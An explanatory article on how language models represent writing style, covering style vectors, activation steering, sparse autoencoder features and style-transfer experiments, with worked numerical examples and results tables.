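# How Language Models Represent Writing Style: Style Vectors, Sparse Features and Style Transfer by Steering

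## What style means here, and how it is looked for inside a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The same model can produce a legal letter, a joke or a passable sonnet, so its internal calculations must vary with the style of the text as well as its subject. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for style in those calculations and have changed the style of a model's output by editing the numbers it computes while it writes. They call this steering. Nearly all the work uses open models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and change, and most of these have about 10 billion parameters (learned weights) or fewer. Researchers still disagree about what they can learn from the edits.

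### Style and content

Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, define content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, use the same distinction and stay out of the older debate about what style is, in which some linguists reserve the word for aesthetic choices and others apply it to all variation in language. The loose definition is good enough for most experiments, but it covers some very different things, as one sentence can show: "The train was late and I missed the meeting."

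| What changes | A rewriting |
|---|---|
| Formality, upwards | Owing to the late arrival of the train, I was unable to attend the meeting. |
| Formality, downwards | train was late, missed the mtg |
| Emotional tone | That useless train was late and I missed the meeting! |
| Genre (a headline) | Late train makes commuter miss meeting |
| An author's manner (Hemingway, roughly) | The train was late. I missed the meeting. That was that. |

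The two changes in formality don't alter the facts. The angry version adds a judgement of the train, and the headline changes "I" to a commuter. The Hemingway version changes several things at once, which is typical of imitating an author. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) describes a writer's identity as an interplay of word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective that no single attribute, such as formality, can represent.

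In their survey, Troiano and her co-authors sort styles by whether the writer intends them. People choose a register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as slang among friends or formal prose in court. They also follow the conventions of a genre, such as the scientific paper. Their age, background and personality also affect how they write, but mostly without their intending it. Troiano and her co-authors class some entries in their hierarchy as borderline between style and content, because changing them means losing much of the content.

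Many papers count sentiment, meaning whether a text speaks well or badly of its subject, as a style, even though turning "the soup was good" into "the soup was bad" changes the claim. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this practice comes from a definition based on data, which the field uses alongside the linguistic one. Given two collections of texts, whatever differs between them counts as style and whatever they share counts as content. Restaurant reviews on Yelp come with star ratings, so researchers could separate low-rated reviews from high-rated ones without paying anyone to label them. Under this definition, even a switch from entertainment to politics is a change of style. The same paper lists sentiment, topic and political leaning as "content preferences", apart from formality, politeness and authorship, and the review *Text Style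 Transfer* (2020) calls it arguable that sentiment is a style at all. We therefore learn less about style from a steering result for sentiment than we would from the same result for formality.

### Rewriting a text and writing a new one

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Jin and colleagues give the example of turning "Come and sit!" into "Please consider taking a seat." Troiano and colleagues write the task as p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output t′ given a desired style s and an input text t. A good output must show the new style, preserve the content of t and read as though a person wrote it.

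In stylised generation, the model receives a prompt, such as a question, and writes a new text in the target style. The prompt sets a topic, but there is no source text whose claims the output must preserve.

Most steering experiments test only stylised generation, which limits what they can show. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) say in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* that their task is not style transfer. They asked Alpaca-7B, an open model, for a personal anecdote about a vacation. It described a beach trip with family and good food when steered towards positive sentiment, and racist abuse and a physical attack on a beach vacation when steered towards negative sentiment. Both answers succeed as stylised generation because they have the intended sentiment, but they would fail as a rewriting of one anecdote in two tones because they describe quite different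 events. Tran and colleagues run the harder test of giving the model a source text and a sample of another writer's prose, and asking for the source's message in the other writer's style.

### Activations, directions and probes

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list using the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. In the Alpaca-7B experiments, each token had 4,096 numbers at each of 33 layers. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

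A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and much of this research is based on the hope that moving the point along the right direction changes a single property of the text, such as its formality. Researchers generally compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

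A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. The most common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for instance that the text is formal. The weights form a vector, so this kind of probe also identifies a direction. Konen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews by their activations. From the third layer onwards, the classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.97. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive review above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

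A probe may find information about style that the model doesn't use when it writes, so Konen and colleagues tested steering separately. A probe may also pick up topic instead of style. Wegmann and Nguyen give the example of job interviews, where people speak more formally than they would in a bar and also talk more about their work. If the data doesn't control for topic, a classifier could score well by labeling every text about jobs formal and every text about drinks informal.

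### Adding a vector while the model writes

Steering goes a step further than probing, because it intervenes. In its usual form it replaces the activation a at a chosen layer with

â = a + λv

where v is the vector for the target style and λ, the steering strength, is a number the experimenter sets. (Some papers write α.) In most of this work v is a style vector: the average activation on texts in the target style minus the average on contrasting texts.

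Suppose an activation had only three numbers, a = (2, −1, 0.5), and that v = (0, 1, −0.5). With λ = 2, the edited activation a + λv is (2, 1, −0.5). The later layers process the edited activation as usual, and the probabilities for the next token shift. The software repeats the addition as the model writes each further token. The model's weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original behaviour.

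Researchers add the vector at different layers. Konen and colleagues edited layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, where probing had worked best. Tran and colleagues edited layers 11 to 31 of Qwen3-4B, and *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector to every layer.

Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B how it defined happiness, once with a vector for modern English at λ = 0.8 and once with a Shakespearean vector at λ = 1.6. Both answers begin by calling happiness "a state of contentment". The modern one then mentions satisfaction and a sense of purpose, while the Shakespearean one uses "wherein" clauses and describes the soul commending itself to the Lord. The Shakespearean answer therefore has older language, but it also introduces religion, which the prompt did not mention.

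### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at the 4,096 numbers one by one does not get far, because a single number tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to re-describe activations in more readable units. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

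z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − p) + q))

x̂ = Dz + r

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and p, q and r are learned offsets. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any negative scores to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between x̂ and x. The dictionary can have many more features than x has numbers, but only a handful are active for any one token. The reasoning is that a whole corpus covers many concepts, but a single sentence covers very few. Each column of D is the direction for one feature.

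In a toy example, activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "formal wording" with direction (1, 0), "trains" with direction (0, 1), and "slang" with direction (−0.8, 0.6). The offsets are zero, K is 2, and the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with x. For x = (3, 2), the scores are 3, 2 and −1.2. The SAE keeps the two highest, so z = (3, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), which is exactly x. The token is strongly formal, about trains, and not slang.

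An experimenter can now edit the activation one feature at a time. Setting "formal wording" to zero gives (0, 2), which leaves the trains untouched. Adding two units of "slang" to the original gives (1.4, 3.2), which is less formal but also 1.2 units further towards trains. Some overlap between features is unavoidable here, because three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. The same is true at full scale whenever the dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers. Only experiments can show how much the overlap matters for real styles.

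The SAE does not supply names like "slang" for its features, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Peng and colleagues reproduce labels such as "Byzantine Empire" and "Something that ends in 'it'", but also "Direct requests or demands", which at least partly describes how something is said. These labels are guesses and may be too broad or too narrow.

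### How researchers score the results

Having people read thousands of outputs is expensive, so most experiments rely on automatic scores. Several of these use separate embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that cosine similarity can measure how alike two texts are. All of the scores have known faults, which affect how far steering results can be trusted. Each score is described below.

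- A style classifier, trained on labelled texts, gives the share of outputs that it assigns to the target style.
- LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, embeds collections of texts so that two by the same author come out closer than two by different authors.
- StyleCAV is the embedding of Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*. It learns to pick out which of two utterances shares an author with a third, when the wrong answer comes from the same online conversation and topic is therefore less of a clue.
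- StyleDistance, by Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, learns partly from the StyleCAV data and partly from near-paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote to differ in one of 40 features, such as active voice or contractions.
- SBERT, from *Sentence-BERT* (2019), embeds sentences by meaning, and so estimates whether an output still says what the source said.
- COMET, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, predicts how human judges would rate a translation, given the source text, the output and a reference translation.
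- ROUGE counts shared wording: single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2), or the longest run of words in the same order, gaps allowed (ROUGE-L).

LUAR and ROUGE scores are easy to misread. In the blog posts of *PersonalBench* (2026), LUAR similarity averaged 0.626 between texts by different authors and 0.756 between texts by the same author, so the useful part of the scale is narrow, and a score of 0.6 would be a poor match there. The meaning of a ROUGE score depends on what the output is compared with. High overlap with the source text suggests that the output has kept the content. Tran and colleagues instead compare the output with the sample of the target author's writing, where high overlap means that the model has copied phrases rather than adopted the author's style.

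### Three views of how models represent style

One view is that a style is a single direction in activation space, and that adding more or less of that direction gives more or less of the style. Another is that a style is a set of sparse features, each responsible for something small such as contractions or exclamation marks, which together make up what a reader recognises as a style. A third view is that style cannot be cleanly separated from content inside these models, so any edit strong enough to change one will also disturb the other. The first two views concern the form of the representation, and either is compatible with accepting part of the third.

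Whether a style is separable depends on whether one looks at language or inside a model. A style is separable in language if people can write two texts that have the same content but differ in that style. Formality is easily separable. Wegmann and Nguyen's test material contains hundreds of such pairs, including "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?" Sentiment is mostly not separable in language, whatever researchers find inside neural networks, because praise and complaint about the same soup are different claims.

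For style to be separable inside a model, some edit to the activations must shift the style by about the same amount whatever the text is about, without changing the topic, facts or claims. The existence of paraphrases does not guarantee that such an edit exists. Style and topic are correlated in ordinary writing. For example, people write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies, so a model that learned from ordinary writing may have learned one direction for "formal and about work". Separation may also be partial. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that completely disentangling style from topic "may be beyond reach" for embeddings trained to recognise authors, and examines how much style they capture.

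The cleanest test of a proposed style direction would use a source text on a topic absent from the texts used to find the direction. The model would rewrite the source with the style vector added at several strengths, and the experimenter would score each rewrite separately for style and for faithfulness to the source.

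## The view that a style is a single direction

If a style is a single direction, the same vector should make a text more formal whether the text is about trains or taxes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) propose a general version of this idea, which many researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that networks represent features of their input as directions, and that the direction from hate to love, for example, stays much the same across a wide range of inputs.

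If a style is a single direction, a modest set of examples should be enough to find it, and the resulting vector should work on prompts unrelated to those examples. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found vectors that do this, at least for tone, with methods that needed steadily less computation.

### From single sentences to whole collections

Steering vectors began as a way to make a model write one particular sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, worked with a version of GPT-2 that has only 117 million parameters. For each target sentence x they started from a random vector z and adjusted it, step by step, to maximise

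Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

This is the log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence when z is added to the model's activations. GPT-2 reproduced test sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia word for word when z was added at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but it reproduced almost nothing when z was added just before the output.

They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive Yelp sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference, multiplied by λ, to the vector of a new sentence. At λ = 2, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant", although at λ = 1.5 the model kept repeating that the taste was bitter. Unlike most later steering work, this is text style transfer, because it starts from the source sentence's own vector. The results were about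 as good as those of older models built for the task, though methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. Even ten sentences per class gave competitive results, but every new sentence needed its own round of optimisation.

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector without optimisation. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added the scaled result to the activations near the start of a third prompt. GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They picked the best of three attempts for demonstrations like this, but a later revision of the paper tests the method quantitatively by having LLaMA-3-8B continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The vector raised the success rate from 42% to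 67% for negative reviews and from 14% to 27% for positive ones, but made the text somewhat less fluent.

The same method also worked for topics. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. Subtraction captures whatever differs between the two prompts, so a vector that changes the text isn't necessarily a vector for style.

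Konen and colleagues replaced the two prompts with labelled collections of texts, and contrasted each style with all the others in its collection. This made it easier to handle styles with no single opposite. It also took only one vector per style, so six emotions needed six vectors, whereas Subramani's arithmetic would need 30 because it uses a separate vector for every move from one style to another. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at a similar method for behaviours such as sycophancy, averaging the differences over many pairs of examples.

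Researchers still estimate steering directions by taking the difference of two averages. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this method widely used, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applies it to stylistic traits such as childlike writing and the use of similes.

### Why subtraction should isolate style

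Suppose that an activation a is the sum of a part c that depends only on content, a part s that depends only on style, and noise e, which covers everything else that varies from text to text:

a = c + s + e

Now average the activations over the texts in the target style (T), do the same for the contrasting texts (O), and subtract:

ā(T) − ā(O) = [c̄(T) − c̄(O)] + [s̄(T) − s̄(O)] + [ē(T) − ē(O)]

If both groups have the same mix of content, the content bracket is zero. The noise bracket shrinks as the number of texts grows, leaving only the difference in style.

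A small example shows how the content cancels. Each activation has two numbers. Writing about food adds (4, 0) and writing about travel adds (0, 0), while a positive tone adds (0, 1) and a negative tone adds (0, −1). Half of the positive texts and half of the negative texts are about food, and the rest are about travel.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Food | (4, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Travel | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
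| Average | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

The difference between the averages is (0, 2), which contains only style, even though food and travel are twice as far apart as positive and negative. Adding (0, 2) to a complaint about food, (4, −1), gives (4, 1), the activation for praise of food. Adding half as much gives (4, 0), the activation for a neutral text about food. The same vector turns a complaint about travel, (0, −1), into praise of travel, (0, 1), so the two topics don't need separate vectors.

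Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of noise. If noise randomly shifts each number by about 1 unit, the error in the difference would be about 1.4 with one text in each group, 0.14 with 100 and 0.014 with 10,000. Since the true difference is 2, a single pair of texts could easily give a misleading estimate, but a few hundred texts would be enough.

Researchers can also use contrast pairs to get the balance they need. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that when the pairs have equal weight, the difference between the two averages equals the average difference within pairs. Any content that both members of a pair share therefore cancels out, even if the topics vary from pair to pair.

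The argument makes several assumptions, and any of them could fail in a real model:

- Content and style add up. A positive tone has to contribute the same (0, 1) to a text about food as to one about travel.
- Both groups have the same mix of content. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a failure in mathematical reasoning, where the two groups came from different stages of the solutions and the vector kept traces of each problem's subject and difficulty.
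- The noise has no pattern. If the formal texts were also longer, the vector would represent length as well as formality.
- The texts in a group share roughly one style. Some angry comments are icy and others shout, and their average may describe neither.
- Later layers treat the added vector as they would treat the same change if it came from the text itself.

The subtraction doesn't test any of these assumptions, because any two groups of texts will produce a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found two measures that predicted how well steering would work across a range of datasets and behaviours. The first is the average cosine similarity between the individual pair differences and the final vector, which should be high if there is one direction. The second is how far apart the two groups lie along the line between their averages, relative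 to the spread within each group.

### Tone and Shakespeare in Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues tested their vectors on three collections: Yelp restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled with six emotions, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. They compared trained vectors with recorded ones. For the trained vectors, they repeated Subramani's optimisation for each text and averaged the results by style. For the recorded vectors, they averaged Alpaca-7B's activations while it processed the texts.

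Training took 150 hours of computing on each of the Yelp and Shakespeare collections, even with texts of more than 50 characters left out, and produced fewer than 500 usable vectors per layer for each. Recording took at most eight hours per collection and covered every text.

Probes mostly did better on the recorded activations too. For Yelp sentiment they were close to perfect at layers 18 to 20. For Shakespearean against modern English, the best AUC was 0.96 with recorded activations and 0.80 with trained vectors. The exception was emotion, where trained vectors scored 0.82 and recorded activations 0.74 at layer 19, but that comparison used only 89 comments. Each probe picks out a direction, so the single-direction view predicts high scores.

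The steered model was tested on 99 prompts. Fifty were factual, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 were subjective, such as what German bread rolls taste like. Automatic classifiers scored the answers for sentiment or emotion.

On the subjective prompts, the recorded vectors moved the scores towards the target and had more effect than the trained vectors. Steering towards positive sentiment worked better than steering towards negative. When the prompt asked how to respond to a rude customer, steering with the joy vector produced an apology and an offer of help, while the anger vector produced a demand for respect. The prompts have little in common with the texts used to make the vectors, so this is good evidence that different topics share a direction, although the Yelp vectors also tended to make the model mention food.

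Steering had almost no effect on the factual prompts. This doesn't necessarily count against the view that a style is a single direction. The vector may move the activations as far as it does on other prompts, but the model may give the next word such a high probability that the shift rarely changes the output. The same λ can therefore have a large effect on one answer and almost none on another.

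Konen and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions. Adding a request to write in a positive or negative manner barely changed the sentiment scores, but the equivalent request for an emotion had a much stronger effect. They claim that vectors give finer control than words like "very", because λ can take any value.

For Shakespearean style there are only sample answers and no scores, although it was the best test of the three. Each original line has a modern counterpart with much the same content, so the two groups should be well balanced in topic and differ in how things are said. The sample answer about happiness still mentions the Lord. Unequal topics are unlikely to explain this. Perhaps the model associates old-fashioned English with religious writing.

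The follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, moved to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and had people rate the answers, but it also tested only emotional tone.

### Does twice the vector have twice the effect?

The single-direction view also makes a prediction about strength. Suppose that later layers judge how positive a text should be by taking the dot product of the activation with some fixed vector w, and that the result sets the log-odds of a positive answer over a negative one. After steering, the log-odds are

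w·(a + λv) + b = (w·a + b) + λ(w·v)

where b is a constant. The log-odds should therefore rise in a straight line as λ increases, with the same slope w·v for every text.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how steering strength affects a model's preference for a concept, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question, they took one answer that showed the concept and one that did not, and tracked the log ratio of the two probabilities. At low strengths, the log ratio changed roughly linearly with steering strength. At higher strengths, the curve bent and then flattened, while the model became less likely to give either answer. They attribute this to large additions moving activations out of the region where training made the later layers reliable. The concepts included psychopathy and power-seeking, which are not really styles, but if tone behaves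 the same way, a single direction describes small changes well but not large ones.

The experiments also compared the difference of averages with vectors trained specifically for steering. On ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, the difference of averages raised Gemma's concept score from 0.48 to 1.16 out of 2, while trained vectors raised it to between 1.70 and 1.85. On the psychopathy test, the difference of averages reached 53% accuracy, barely above the unsteered model's 50%, while trained vectors reached at least 97%. The direction that separates two averages evidently doesn't always have the most influence on the output.

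### One vector per writer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, applied the idea to individual writers. Their method, StyleVector, compares each text a user wrote with a neutral version. For example, if a user has written many news headlines, GPT-3.5 writes a neutral headline for each article. The researchers then run Llama-2-7B-chat on the article followed by the user's headline, and again on the article followed by the neutral one, and record the last token's activation each time. Both headlines describe the same article, so most of the content should cancel when they subtract one activation from the other.

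They tried three ways of turning these activations into a vector:

- the average of the paired differences;
- the weights of a logistic regression that separates the user's texts from the neutral ones;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most.

The choice between averaging and PCA can matter. Suppose that two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their average is (0, 2), the shift they have in common. Ordinary PCA would return (1, 0), the direction in which they vary, and miss the shared shift. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that when every pair differs by the same vector, averaging recovers it exactly and PCA may not. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a mirror image of each difference, here (−1, −2) and (1, −2), which makes (0, 1) the direction of greatest variation.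 They found that all three methods improved on the unsteered model, and they used the plain average for their main results.

They added each user's vector at one layer for every new token, choosing the layer and strength on separate validation data. The comparison included four other ways to personalise the model. Two of them retrieved the user's earlier texts and put them in the prompt, and two trained a small add-on to the model for each user. These are the ROUGE-L scores against what the user actually wrote:

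| Task | Unsteered Llama 2 | Best of the four other methods | Style vector | Gain over unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 | 0.2% |
| Reddit posts | 0.1299 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 | 4.7% |
| Product reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1448 | 5.0% |
| News headlines | 0.0398 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 | 3.2% |
| Paper titles | 0.1086 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 | 25.8% |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2827 | 12.8% |

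The style vector scored highest in every task, and it needs about 0.01 megabytes of storage per user, compared with 17 for a trained add-on. Reversing the vector's sign lowered the scores below those of the unsteered model, as we would expect if the vector marks a real direction with the user's way of writing at one end.

The scores are a poor measure of style, though. Both ROUGE-L and the paper's other score, METEOR, reward shared wording, and METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. One user, who wrote about child safety, liked two-part headlines with a colon in the middle. The real headline for one article was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". Llama 2 wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use" without steering, and "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" with it. The steered headline is clearly closer in style. ROUGE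 software usually compares words and ignores punctuation, which gives the steered headline a ROUGE-L score of 0.20 and the unsteered one 0.12. But an invented headline, "Tips for teens to stay safe on social media", would score 0.63 despite having no colon or second part.

The big gain on paper titles may also be partly due to the vector making the titles shorter. METEOR, which penalizes extra words less, rose by only 10.2% on that task.

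In a further test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite the same user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks, then recalculated the vector. The model's new headline ended "A Must-Read for Parents!" When they removed the colons from the old headlines instead, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". Each time, they changed the style of the examples but kept the subject, and the style of the output changed to match. The test covers only one user and one article, but it is a much better test of style than a ROUGE score.

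The method also has a confound. All the users are human and all the neutral texts come from a machine, so part of every user's vector may represent human writing in general. The probes, which distinguished users' texts from neutral ones with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer, may also have relied partly on this difference. However, the vectors do seem to reflect some individual habits. When Zhang and colleagues clustered them, one group consisted of users who like to start headlines with a number and end them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)". The researchers suspect that a single vector mixes a user's vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation, which separate vectors might keep apart.

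### One style, two unrelated vectors

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, used a score closer to style. They had Qwen3-4B write abstracts of scientific papers in the manner of 203 authors, given three sample abstracts from each, and measured how often an authorship classifier matched the results to the right author. The classifier also responds to topic. It was right for 31.0% of the abstracts that the model wrote with no information about the author and 53.2% of the authors' real abstracts, so steering had room to raise the score by about 22 points.

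The experiment tested the balance assumption directly by comparing two types of vector. The balanced type contrasted each author's abstracts with neutral ones that the model had written about the same papers. The unbalanced type followed Konen and colleagues and contrasted each author's abstracts with those of all the other authors, who write about other things. At layers 18 to 20, the balanced type scored 36.0% on validation data and the unbalanced type 34.0%. Balance seems to help, but the difference is about four abstracts.

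On the test data, the balanced vectors scored 34.5%, 3.5 points better than no steering. Popp and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict a vector directly from the three samples, and its vectors scored 35.0%. Although the two methods did about equally well, their vectors were no more similar than unrelated vectors would be, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05 at the three layers compared.

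This complicates the search for a single direction for an author's style, although the gains are small, and Popp and colleagues admit that the predicted vectors may only push the text towards human-written abstracts in general. The result is also compatible with the single-direction view. Suppose again that later layers measure style by the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector w = (1, 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to an activation raises the dot product by 1, even though these two vectors are at right angles. A model could therefore have one direction for a style and still respond to many different steering vectors, as long as each of them points partly along it. A steering vector can work without being the model's own direction for the style, and a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

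## The view that a style is a set of sparse features

Zhang and colleagues suspected that their vector for one writer mixed vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation. If a style is a set of sparse features, most style vectors are such mixtures. A vector for casual writing would then add contractions, exclamation marks and slang together, whereas an SAE might let an experimenter add only the contractions.

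### A style vector as a sum of features

The SAE formula x̂ = Dz + r shows what a style vector would be made of. The offset r is the same for every text, so it cancels when we subtract the average for the contrasting texts (O) from the average for the target style (T). Apart from whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, this leaves

ā(T) − ā(O) ≈ D[z̄(T) − z̄(O)]

The style vector is therefore a weighted sum of feature directions. Each feature's weight is the difference between its average levels in the two groups, as in this invented example:

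| Feature | Average in casual texts | Average in formal texts | Weight in the style vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Exclamation marks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Food | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trains | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding this style vector would also make the model write more about food, as adding Konen and colleagues' Yelp vectors tended to do. An experimenter who could identify the vector's separate parts could leave out the part that represents food.

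A large dictionary can express almost any vector as a sum like this, so the sum itself is no evidence for the sparse-feature view. The view also requires a fairly small number of features to account for most of the style, and each should have a recognisable effect when an experimenter changes it alone. Researchers have mostly tested this by searching for features and steering with them, rather than by breaking existing style vectors into features.

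### Steering a translation towards one translator

Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, tried to make a model translate novels in the style of a particular translator. As in text style transfer, the source text determines the output's content, but two professionals can translate the same sentence quite differently. One translator rendered an Italian sentence as "The sea plays funny tricks", and another as "The sea makes extraordinary changes." By default, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The sea makes of these jokes."

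The novels were in German, Russian, Chinese, Italian, Dutch, French and Japanese, and each had two human translations into English. The method, contrastive SAE steering, has five steps:

1. For each of 20 examples, the researchers write two prompts. One pairs the source text with the chosen translator's version, and the other pairs it with a contrasting version.
2. They run the model on both prompts, record the last token's activation at one layer, and use an SAE to turn it into feature activations.
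3. They score each feature by its mutual information with the type of prompt, and keep 40 of the highest-scoring features.
4. They calculate the average level of each chosen feature for each type of prompt.
5. While the model translates a new passage, they raise any feature of the chosen translator that is below its average, and lower any feature of the contrasting version that is above its average. A multiplier, α, sets the strength of the whole edit.

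Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a feature is either on or off. If it is on for all 20 of the chosen translator's prompts and none of the 20 others, it identifies the type of prompt completely, which gives 1 bit of information. A feature that is on for 15 of the translator's prompts and 5 of the others gives about 0.19 bits, and one that is on for 10 of each gives none. An SAE has thousands of features, so some could score well on 40 prompts by chance, and testing on new passages guards against this.

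The fifth step differs from adding a style vector, which makes the same change at every token. If a feature of the chosen translator averages 4, the method raises it when it is at 1 but leaves it unchanged when it is already at 6.

To score the results, Scalena and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart translations by the first translator, the second translator and the unsteered model. Their accuracy averaged 86%, ranging from 77% for Japanese to 99% for Chinese. Two people who tried to tell human from machine translations in 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* were right only about 60% of the time, so the classifiers probably rely on differences that many readers would miss. The main comparison did not include human ratings of the steered translations. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the chosen translator, with the COMET score for translation quality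 in brackets.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.10 (0.69) | 0.08 (0.71) | 0.08 (0.70) |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 (0.69) | 0.31 (0.73) | 0.32 (0.73) |
| Plain vector addition | 0.22 (0.67) | 0.24 (0.70) | 0.36 (0.70) |
| ReFT, a trained edit to the activations | 0.22 (0.70) | 0.34 (0.67) | 0.38 (0.70) |
| SAE steering, contrast with the model's own translation | 0.27 (0.70) | 0.33 (0.72) | 0.31 (0.72) |
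| SAE steering, contrast with the other translator | 0.27 (0.69) | 0.35 (0.73) | 0.33 (0.72) |

SAE steering did best on the smallest model, without lowering translation quality. On Gemma 2 9B it was barely ahead of ReFT, although ReFT lowered the COMET score. On Llama, plain vector addition and ReFT both did better. Scalena and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt, which leaves less for steering to add. Llama was also at a disadvantage because its only available SAE was for layer 19, whereas the researchers could choose the best layer for each Gemma model.

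The comparison with plain vector addition was slightly uneven. The researchers tried many values of α for SAE steering on Gemma 2 2B before choosing 5, but took the plain vector's multiplier of 2 from earlier work. Tuning that multiplier too might have narrowed the gap between 0.22 and 0.27.

Some of the SAE method's gain also came from making the text look human in general. On Gemma 2 2B, with the model's own translation as the contrast, the classifier gave 0.27 to the chosen translator and 0.12 to the other. Plain vector addition scored 0.22 and 0.05, so it was more specific to the chosen translator. On Llama, SAE steering scored 0.31 and 0.28, so it hardly distinguished the two translators. Using the other translator's text as the contrast should help because both sides are then human, and it did raise the scores slightly on the two larger models.

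At a steering strength (α) of 3 or below, SAE steering on Gemma 2 2B worked about as well as putting examples in the prompt. From 10 upwards, translation quality dropped sharply. At values up to 150, the classifier labelled nearly all the output in some languages as human, although much of it was incoherent. A high classifier score is therefore little evidence of success unless the COMET score also stays high.

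Scalena and colleagues also compared how steering and prompting affect the model's activations. They trained linear probes on activations from prompts with 20 examples to predict whether the translation would be in a human style, then applied the same probes to steered activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe detected the style in 94% of the cases where steering had turned a machine-like translation into a human-like one, and in 7% of the cases where steering had failed. The figures for Gemma 2 9B were 93% and 12%. The researchers conclude that prompting and steering probably work through similar mechanisms.

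However, a linear probe measures position along a single direction, so this result is equally consistent with the view that a style is a single direction. The 40 features may work because together they move the activation the right way along one direction. Scalena and colleagues leave interpreting the features to future work. Some may represent archaic wording or sentence rhythm, but others could represent the spelling of a character's name, which might identify a translator just as reliably.

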